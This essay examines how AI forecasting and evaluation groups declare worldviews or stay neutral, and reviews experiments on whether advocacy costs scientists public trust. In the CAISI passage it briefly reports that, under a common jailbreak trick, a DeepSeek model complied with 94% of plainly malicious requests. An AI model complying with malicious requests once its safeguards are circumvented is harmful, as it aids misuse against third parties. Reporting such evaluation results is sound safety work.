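The AI Futures Project now publishes both forecasts and policy advice. On 10 November 2026 it published a forecast titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". On the same day it proposed that companies disclose how they divide their computing power between uses, as a first step towards controlling the pace of development. It published a second proposal eight days later. The forecast makes the proposals look urgent, so a reader who dislikes the proposals has a motive to doubt the forecast.

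But the group's members have also changed their forecasts in a direction that doesn't help its campaign. During 2025, they came to expect advanced AI later, and said so.

### How the group marked its own scenario

In February 2026, five months before Plan A, Eli Lifland and Kokotajlo checked the scenario's predictions for 2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) scores each numerical prediction for pace, where 1 means that progress matched the scenario and 0.5 means it was half as fast. They estimated that overall progress was about 65% of the predicted pace, so a year of the scenario would take about 18 months.

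The accuracy of the predictions varied a lot. The scenario had predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. The best score reached only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation was lower than predicted.

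Lifland and Kokotajlo could have given themselves a higher score. If they had averaged the 15 predictions instead of the categories, the mean would have been 75% and the median 84%. They chose the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which would have dominated the result.

They also disclosed an error in a graph they had shared with the scenario. METR's 80% time horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace that a central version of their forecasting model implied, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown on the faulty graph. They could have reported only the first number, which made the forecast look almost perfect.

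Uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up research on AI software, also got a low mark. When the AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, it had not seen METR's trial in which AI tools slowed developers down, and it overestimated how much AI was already helping. By the end of 2025, it thought uplift had only reached the level from which the scenario started. In a discussion at Second Thoughts, one of the graders said this change of mind was the main reason for the category's score of 17%. The graders still measured progress against the original estimate, though the AI Futures Project told another reader that this method was arguably too harsh on the scenario.

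People who publish a forecast want it to be right, and people who warn about fast progress want others to see that it is fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo had both reasons to give a higher mark, so the fact that they chose the lower one is good evidence that they tried to be fair. The group later said the figure was more like 75%. That revision deserves more scrutiny, because it makes both the forecast and the warning look better.

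Their marks for the predictions without numbers are less convincing. They judged most of these to be on pace, often with a comment such as "fairly accurate". One reader objected that the scenario never defined how often "frequently" updated models would change. The reader had imagined daily or weekly training and gave the prediction a B or B-minus.

Forecasters as well as campaigners have overestimated progress. In one survey, the typical prediction for SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025 was 88%, but the actual score was 81%. The same forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half. However, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later. So people's general expectations of AI show up in their forecasts, whether or not they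 have shared those expectations.

The AI Futures Project could make its next check of its predictions more convincing by deciding in advance how much each one counts and letting a sceptic grade them.

### STABL's declared worldview

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two well-known sceptics of fast timelines, announced a research nonprofit called STABL on 10 November 2026, the same day as the AI Futures Project's forecast. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet and rejects the idea that it is like a separate species. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says he expects AI to transform the economy over decades, not months or years.

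STABL sets out its worldview in four theses, which in short are:

1. Advanced AI is a transformative technology that could benefit society broadly.
2. The pace of change in society will depend more on how quickly people and organisations adapt than on how quickly AI improves.
3. Existing institutions provide stability but need serious reform.
4. Society needs many defences against AI's risks. Alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend, is only one of them, and resilience must become central.

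STABL takes a stance on both AI progress and policy. It promises "analysis and advocacy" for defences beyond both alignment and limits on access to powerful models. Its founders had taken positions on policy before. *The newsletter at a glance*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, lists a May 2026 essay on whether AI's risks require extraordinary government intervention, subtitled "Let's not skip the hard work of AI governance".

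STABL also plans to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. Its project CRUX gives AI agents long, messy tasks that a program can't mark, and STABL intends to repeat the tests as models improve. It also wants to test rival theories of AI progress. For example, it will ask whether doing better on tasks with checkable answers leads to better performance in real work, and whether progress carries over to tasks for which good training data is scarce.

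The first results fit its founders' expectations. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected the agents' output. Two cases are too few to say how often agents would fail.

**Does it help readers to know STABL's worldview?** It tells them which results should surprise them. Let $C$ be the claim that agents can't yet do open-ended research. When a group reports that agents failed, a reader should update as follows:

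$$\text{new odds of } C = \text{old odds of } C \times \frac{P(\text{report} \mid C)}{P(\text{report} \mid \text{not } C)}$$

Suppose a reader thinks STABL would report failure 95% of the time if $C$ were true, and 40% of the time if it were false, because it might choose unusually hard tasks. The ratio is about 2.4, so a report of failure should raise the reader's confidence in $C$ from 50% to about 70%. Suppose also that a group that fears fast progress would report failure 80% of the time if $C$ were true and 10% of the time if it were false. The ratio is 8, so the same report from this group should raise the reader's confidence from 50% to about 89%.

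These numbers are invented, which is the difficulty with this method. Readers can learn from a declaration which way a group might be biased, but not by how much. A reader who assumes the bias is enormous will learn nothing from the group's work, however careful it is.

A finding is more reliable when groups with different views agree on it. METR worries much more than STABL's founders about losing control of AI, but both found that agents failed at open-ended research tasks, which in METR's case meant designing AI evaluations.

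A group's worldview can also determine which questions it asks, and STABL says that its own will influence how it formulates them. Its example is medicine, where some people predict that superintelligence will quickly cure nearly all diseases, and others reply that clinical trials will still take years. STABL wants to find out how to make the trials faster. This is a useful question, but it rests on the assumption that trials are what will hold medicine back.

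The second thesis is most at risk of becoming an assumption. Evidence could refute this prediction, but better AI alone would not. If agents began to write excellent research papers next year, STABL could reply that hospitals and law firms still needed a decade to change, and it might be right. STABL could make the thesis testable by saying in advance how quickly an industry would have to change to prove it wrong.

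STABL complains that people worried about superintelligence have chosen to work on self-improvement, so much of the research shares their assumptions. This is a good reason to want a group like STABL in the field, but a group founded on four theses will also attract people who agree with them. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) devote a section of *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* to how hard it is to understand one worldview when committed to another, and this difficulty presumably applies to their own staff too.

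Some of their critics object to the worldview for different reasons than the AI Futures Project does. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk in a series on AI in education, Watters (2026) treats the word "normal" as a rhetorical choice that people should resist.

### A benchmark maker that wants general AI

The ARC Prize Foundation is open about wanting progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it tries to encourage with prizes and benchmarks. Its founders, François Chollet and Mike Knoop, also started a company, Ndea, to try to build AGI. The foundation doesn't claim that its work has a neutral effect. It makes tests that are easy for people and hard for AI so that researchers will work on what current models lack.

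The ARC Prize Foundation's benchmark ARC-AGI-3 puts a model in a series of simple games without telling it the rules or the goal. On 3 September 2026 the foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the information available to the model as it works.

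OpenAI said that Astra "saturates" the benchmark. The foundation treated 62.7% as the figure for comparing companies' models, and said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. The scores came out on the same day, so the 37-point difference was not progress over time. The Next Web made the same point in its headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

Someone comparing models needs to test them all with the same software, but someone who wants to know what OpenAI's product can do may care more about the 99.9% score. The foundation published both scores and explained the difference, although its enthusiasm for AGI could have tempted it to publicise only the higher one.

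The foundation's refusal to call Astra AGI is weaker evidence of impartiality. Chollet has said that AGI will have arrived when nobody can make tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. A foundation that makes such tasks would have much less to do once it announced this, so it has a reason to be cautious as well as a reason to be enthusiastic. Still, it has been consistent. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the foundation's first benchmark within a cost limit, and 87.5% with far more computing power. Chollet published both figures and wrote that he didn't think o3 was AGI.

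### Reports that can't recommend policies

Official scientific reports take a different approach, borrowed from climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) aims to inform policy without prescribing it. In 2018, for instance, it reported that carbon dioxide emissions would have to fall by about 45% between 2010 and 2030 to keep warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot, but it left governments to decide whether to aim for that limit. Epoch AI follows much the same rule when it describes the consequences of a compute threshold.

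The rule restrains the scientists, but governments can still influence the text because they must approve each line of the IPCC's summary for policymakers. In April 2014, some governments objected to figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, which could have affected who had to make cuts under the next climate treaty. The objections kept the figures out of the summary, which is the part most officials read, but the much longer full report still included them.

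The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also informs policy without recommending any. Its first full edition, in January 2025, described an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which is a form of inductive risk. If governments act on weak evidence, their measures may be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, they may be unprepared for a sudden danger. The report explains the consequences of each mistake and leaves governments to decide which is worse.

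In 2023 Bengio signed an open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The rule applies to the report and not to its chair, much as Epoch's neutrality doesn't apply to its staff. Other contributors make it harder for his opinions to determine the text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) credits people from Apollo Research, the think tank Demos, the Carnegie Endowment and the Chinese organisation Concordia AI.

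Countries nominate members of an advisory panel for the International AI Safety Report, but the writers have the final say, and governments don't approve the text line by line. This protects the findings better than the IPCC's procedure does. It also makes the report easier for governments to dismiss later, since they haven't approved it. The report isn't entirely separate from governments, because its secretariat is at the UK AI Security Institute.

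A report's choice of subject can also favour one side. The International AI Safety Report is mainly about the risks of general-purpose AI and how to reduce them, so its readers would learn much more about AI's dangers than its benefits. The United Nations chose a wider subject for its own panel, which must also avoid prescribing policy. The panel's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) assesses "opportunities, risks and impacts". Neither choice is wrong, but both were made before anyone had looked at the evidence.

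### Two governments rename their institutes

Britain and the United States each set up an AI Safety Institute after a 2023 summit on AI safety. Both countries then changed government, and both renamed their institutes in 2025.

In February 2025 the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the country's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It will therefore probably be little help to someone who wants to know whether AI treats job applicants unfairly.

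The change narrowed the institute's work less than its new name suggests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December, covered cyberattacks and biology, but also people's use of chatbots for emotional support, which has little to do with security. The institute's scientists seem to have kept some freedom to choose their subjects.

The United States went further in June 2025, when the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, replaced the US institute with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said that people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. CAISI still tests models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, but its new tasks included assessing foreign AI systems and opposing "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. Opposing regulation is a policy position, and the government assigned it to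 the same body that tests the models.

CAISI's evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek, published at the end of September 2025, found that DeepSeek's models performed worse than leading American ones and were much easier to misuse. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also measured how often the models repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party. Lutnick presented the results as proof that American AI dominates, and warned that relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

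The measurements may well be right, and other researchers can repeat many of the tests because anyone can download DeepSeek's models. But the evaluation had no matching test for misleading claims favoured by Washington, and such a test would not have served CAISI's new mandate. The findings could be impartial even though the government's position determined what CAISI looked for.

A mandate can also protect government scientists. If an institute's job includes testing for biological weapons, a minister who wants good news about AI will find it awkward to ask why it is doing so. That protection lasts only until a minister rewrites the mandate, which took less than two years in both countries. A nonprofit's donors can change their minds too, but a group with several donors doesn't depend on one election.

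Governments may not want to rely only on their own institutes. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, participants in the 2026 summits generally agreed that the world also needs independent evaluators outside these institutes.

### The groups compared

| Group | Declared view | Policy advice | Type and funding | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | The race to superintelligence should slow down | Yes, including an international deal | Nonprofit, donations | Publishes and marks its own predictions |
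| STABL | Institutions, more than capabilities, set the pace of change | Yes, especially on resilience | Nonprofit | States its assumptions |
| ARC Prize Foundation | Progress towards AGI is good | Not a main activity | Nonprofit, donations | Tests all models with the same software |
| International AI Safety Report | None | None | Governments, with a British secretariat | Writers from many organisations have the final say |
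| UK AI Security Institute | The government's: AI is a security matter | Advises the government | Public money | Shares its testing software |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | The government's: America should lead in AI | Advises the government and develops voluntary standards | Public money | Publishes results that others can partly repeat |
| Epoch AI | None | None | Nonprofit, mostly Coefficient Giving | Names its clients and keeps editorial control |
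| METR | The world should avoid losing control of AI | Some | Nonprofit, several donors | Takes no payment from AI companies |

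## Do experts lose public trust when they advocate?

Epoch AI stays neutral partly because it expects fewer people to believe a group with an agenda. Researchers have tested similar claims about climate scientists, health experts and a scientific journal. They found that experts who recommend a policy usually lose little credibility with the public, while those who side with a political party can lose a lot, mostly among the other party's supporters. None of these experiments involved AI evaluators, so the results apply to groups like Epoch and METR only by analogy.

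*Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 71,922 people and found that in most countries, most respondents trusted scientists and agreed that they should engage more in society and policymaking. But engaging in policymaking could mean answering a minister's questions or campaigning for a law, and respondents may have pictured scientists who agree with them. The researchers also warn that distrust among even a small minority could affect how governments use scientific evidence.

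### A climate scientist's Facebook post

In 2014 John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University ran an experiment on how people react when a scientist takes a position. They showed American adults a short biography of a fictional scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and a Facebook post promoting an interview he had given. The post had six versions. In the mildest, Wilson reported that atmospheric carbon dioxide had passed 400 parts per million. In others he discussed the risks and benefits of several policies, called for action without saying what kind, or argued for a specific policy.

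Only the call to build more nuclear power plants lowered Wilson's credibility, according to The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?*, an account by one of Kotcher's colleagues. Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests* reports that the loss was slight. Wilson's call to cut emissions from coal-fired power stations, also a specific demand, did not lower his credibility. Kotcher's team suspected that people had objected to nuclear power rather than to advocacy itself.

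The experiment had 1,235 participants, according to IFLScience's *Scientists Shouldn't Be Too Scared of the Public When Discussing Climate Change*, or only about 200 for each version of the post, so the researchers could have missed a small loss of credibility. Participants also saw only the post, not the interview, and rated every version as more scientific than political. *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017) reports that the climate scientist Simon Donner welcomed the findings but warned other scientists not to treat them as a "green light".

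In a larger follow-up by the same group, *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017), 2,453 Americans read part of a newspaper article by Wilson about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. Some read only about the risks. Others also read a proposal for a law, either mild or controversial.

Wilson's mild proposals never hurt his credibility, and those on climate change and severe weather improved it. Of his controversial proposals, the call for compulsory flu jabs lowered his rating by 0.38 points on an eight-point scale, and the call for limits on coastal building raised it by 0.26. Those on marijuana and climate change made no clear difference.

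Beall and colleagues suggest that people react more strongly to a policy that would affect them personally. Everybody would need the flu jab, but few people own coastal land. This explanation is plausible, though they thought of it after seeing the results.

They also asked participants why they thought Wilson had written the article. People who thought he wanted to serve the public found him more credible, and people who thought he wanted to promote himself found him less so. People who thought he was trying to persuade them did not find him less credible on any topic. These are only correlations, and someone who already trusted Wilson would probably assume better motives.

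### When *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden

In 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for US president and criticised Donald Trump's handling of the pandemic. For *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, Zhang (2023) recruited 4,260 Americans in summer 2021. Half, chosen at random, read about the endorsement, and the rest read about the journal's new visual design. Zhang analysed the answers of the 3,885 who preferred either Biden or Trump.

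Among Trump supporters, the endorsement lowered trust in *Nature*'s knowledge by 0.85 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary) and trust in its impartiality by 0.63. By comparison, Wilson's call for compulsory flu jabs lowered trust in him by about 0.27. Zhang also offered everyone articles about vaccines and new Covid variants. About 37% of the Trump supporters who had read about the design asked for *Nature*'s article, compared with about 23% of those who had read about the endorsement.

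Biden supporters' trust in *Nature*'s knowledge rose by only 0.11 standard deviations. If a share $s$ of the journal's readers support Trump and the rest support Biden, the average change in trust is

$$\text{change} = -0.85s + 0.11(1 - s)$$

This is negative whenever $s$ is above about 11%, so on these figures an endorsement would raise average trust only if almost nine in ten readers already preferred the candidate. Zhang also found that the endorsement of Biden hardly changed what people thought of either candidate.

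One of Zhang's results is more encouraging for an organisation that wants people to believe its findings. He showed participants a statement, attributed to *Nature*, that 97% of climate scientists accept human-caused climate change. People who had read about the journal's endorsement were about as likely to believe in the consensus as those who hadn't. But many Americans had made up their minds about climate change years earlier. Few people have a firm opinion about a new AI model's time horizon, so their trust in the source may matter more.

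Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin (2024), in *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise During COVID-19"*, reanalysed Zhang's data without running a new experiment. They confirmed that the endorsement reduced Trump supporters' trust in *Nature*, but found weaker evidence for Zhang's claim that it also reduced trust in American scientists in general. Zhang questioned people only once, so neither study shows how long the effect lasts.

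### Scientists who post about politics

Individual scientists can lose credibility over party politics too. In a working paper, *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024) asked 1,700 Americans to rate invented academics with political views based on real tweets. They repeated the experiment with another 2,000 people and got the same main results. The table shows how the first group rated each kind of scientist compared with a politically neutral one.

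| Scientist's apparent politics | Credibility | Willingness to read the scientist's opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Strong Republican | 39% lower | 42% lower |
| Moderate Republican | 9% lower | 8% lower |
| Moderate Democrat | 7% lower | 4.5% lower |
| Strong Democrat | 11% lower | 10.7% lower |

Neutral scientists were the most trusted on average because they put off neither side. But Democrats trusted Democratic-leaning scientists about as much, and Republicans generally preferred scientists who were moderate Republicans. This supports Epoch's belief that having an agenda reduces trust, at least if the agenda is partisan and the organisation wants readers in both parties.

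Experts can also lose trust without advocating, however. In a further task, Alabrese and colleagues found that economists could lose credibility with Republicans just by sharing research that clashed with Republican views on a politically charged subject. Similarly, people who think AI is overhyped may distrust METR for reporting rapid progress, even if nobody at METR gives an opinion about it.

### Does it help to declare an opinion or a funder?

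Some people think experts should admit their values because it is more honest than claiming to have none. Elliott, McCright and colleagues (2017), in *Values in environmental research*, tested how the public reacts by showing 494 American online workers a slide from a talk by a fictional scientist about bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical in plastics that may harm health. Depending on the version, the scientist said he put economic growth first, said he put public health first, or didn't mention his values, and he concluded either that BPA was harmful or that it wasn't.

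Declaring a preference made people think less of the expert. His rating on a seven-point scale covering qualities such as honesty and competence fell by 0.75 points if he favoured economic growth and by 0.31 if he favoured public health.

How much trust the scientist lost depended on what he had found. Among people who put public health first, a scientist who shared this priority lost 0.63 points if he concluded that BPA was harmful, but only 0.04 if he concluded that it wasn't. Even people who agreed with his values seem to have trusted him less for reaching the conclusion they expected of him. These groups were small, and the participants were younger, more educated and more liberal than the American public, so Elliott and colleagues call the results exploratory.

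If people judge METR the same way, its stated fear of losing control of AI would reduce their trust in its alarming findings more than in its reassuring ones. They would discount its report that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed, but not its finding that AI tools had slowed developers down.

Declaring a funder can also reduce trust. Elliott and colleagues cite evidence that people think less of research when they learn that industry paid for it, and Beall and colleagues cite a study in which people trusted university-funded scientists more than privately funded ones. METR's refusal to take company money should therefore increase public trust in it, while Epoch probably loses some trust by publishing its client list.

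If Epoch hid its clients, people might react much worse when they found out. There is a hint of this in Zhang's experiment, where the endorsement reduced trust in *Nature* two to three times as much among Trump supporters who had thought it very unlikely as among those who had been sure of it. The surprise may have made them angrier, or those who expected the endorsement may have already lost as much trust in *Nature* before the experiment began. To find out whether secrecy makes the loss bigger, researchers would have to compare people who learn of an opinion or a funder at the start with people who discover it after they have come to trust the source.

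### Why did Wilson lose less than *Nature*?

To explain why *Nature* lost more credibility than Wilson, Zhang uses Donner's idea that advocacy is a continuum, from reporting facts to telling people what to do about them. Experts risk more credibility the further they go along it, and asking people to vote for a candidate goes further than recommending a policy.

This explanation fits the difference between the two studies but not the results within them. Wilson's credibility did not fall steadily as his statements became more forceful, and his controversial proposal on coastal building made him more credible. A better explanation is that people trust experts less when those experts support something people dislike. Many people dislike nuclear power or compulsory vaccination, and almost everyone favours one candidate in a presidential election.

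*Nature* is also an institution, whereas Wilson spoke only for himself. Readers can dismiss one scientist's opinion as his own, but an endorsement by a journal might make them doubt everything it publishes. Neither Kotcher's team nor Zhang compared an individual with an institution, so their experiments can't show how much this difference matters. Alabrese and colleagues' results suggest it isn't the whole explanation, because the individual scientists in their study lost a lot of credibility when they sounded strongly partisan.

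All these experiments also measure first impressions. An organisation that takes a position will repeat it for years, and its opponents will argue against it. Beall and colleagues point out that their participants saw no opposing arguments. Over time, people might forget an endorsement, or they might come to see the organisation mainly as a campaigner.

### A chief executive who wants AI to slow down

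Wilson's general call for action on climate change is the closest match in these experiments to Beth Barnes's statement that AI development should go much more slowly, and it did him no noticeable harm. So most of the public would probably trust METR about as much after hearing her statement as before, though they might discount METR's alarming findings a little, as in the BPA experiment.

This prediction depends on AI staying out of party politics. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, and Bernie Sanders, who sits with the Democrats, have both pressed for more control over AI companies. If one party backed a slowdown and the other opposed it, the experiment by Alabrese and colleagues would be a better guide, and the loss of trust could be much larger.

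Barnes's warning about human extinction is also far more extreme than anything Wilson said. People who find it absurd might distrust METR's measurements too, especially since she runs the organisation. Others might take the measurements more seriously because someone with her access is so worried.

Wilson may also have had more freedom to advocate than a woman would, according to The Conversation, which notes that he looked like the stereotype of a scientist, an older white man. The Psychologist describes a study of disruptive climate activism that also gave its scientist a man's name. Its researchers worried that the same behaviour could make a woman seem arrogant or incompetent. Alabrese and colleagues found that a scientist's gender made no significant difference to credibility overall, but this doesn't show whether women lose more credibility than men when they take a position.

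### An institution that endorses a named law

Suppose METR endorsed a bill that required AI companies to report serious incidents. If voters in both parties liked the idea, METR would probably lose little trust and might gain some, as Wilson did with his mild proposals. Endorsing a bill that took away a chatbot people use every day would be more like advocating the compulsory flu jab. If the president attacked a bill METR had endorsed and his party voted against it, METR's position would start to resemble *Nature*'s.

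A bill can become a party issue after METR endorses it, and METR couldn't fully control that. Supporting a measure such as incident reporting would be less risky than supporting one senator's bill. METR's president, Chris Painter, did roughly this when he asked the Senate for more disclosure.

An endorsement by one evaluator might also reduce trust in others. Zhang thinks a journal's endorsement may reduce trust in scientists in general only if the journal is as famous as *Nature*, which people see as typical of science. METR is one of the best-known names in a small field, so some readers might trust Epoch less because of something METR said. But Zhang's evidence for this kind of damage was weaker than the evidence for the other results.

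But endorsing a law could have larger benefits than *Nature*'s endorsement, because it can succeed by convincing a few legislators, without changing what voters think.

### Officials, companies and other researchers

Evaluators need officials to use their results and companies to give them access, but these experiments tested neither group. The closest professional group was the 135 journalists surveyed by Alabrese and colleagues. The journalists rated Republican scientists 33% less credible than neutral ones but showed no clear bias against Democratic scientists, probably because many of them were liberal. Conservative journalists showed a comparable bias against Democratic scientists, so people who assess sources for a living can be as partisan about them as everyone else.

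Officials might care less than the public about an evaluator's opinions, because their staff can examine its methods. Or they might care more, because they need evidence that their opponents can't easily dismiss. A senator who believed METR's numbers might still not cite them if colleagues would call METR a campaign group, so METR could lose influence in the Senate without losing that senator's trust.

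Anthropic can check many of METR's findings against its own data, so it doesn't need to rely on METR's reputation to judge them. But even a company that thought METR completely accurate might refuse access to a group that campaigned against it, and the credibility ratings in these experiments don't measure that risk.

The opinion of other researchers matters too. *Advocacy – defending science or destroying it?*, a 2025 study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, distinguishes a scientist's credibility with the public from credibility with other scientists, who are the only ones who can judge whether the work is objective. An evaluator that campaigns can reassure its peers by publishing its methods and data, though this is harder for METR when a company has redacted the evidence.

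Researchers could test the effect of advocacy on officials directly by showing the same METR result to several hundred legislative staff. They could tell a random third that METR has no position on the pace of AI, a third that its chief executive wants a slowdown, and a third that METR has endorsed a particular bill. They would then ask the staff whether they believe the result and, separately, whether they would use it in a hearing. Afterwards, the researchers would have to explain which of the three descriptions was true.
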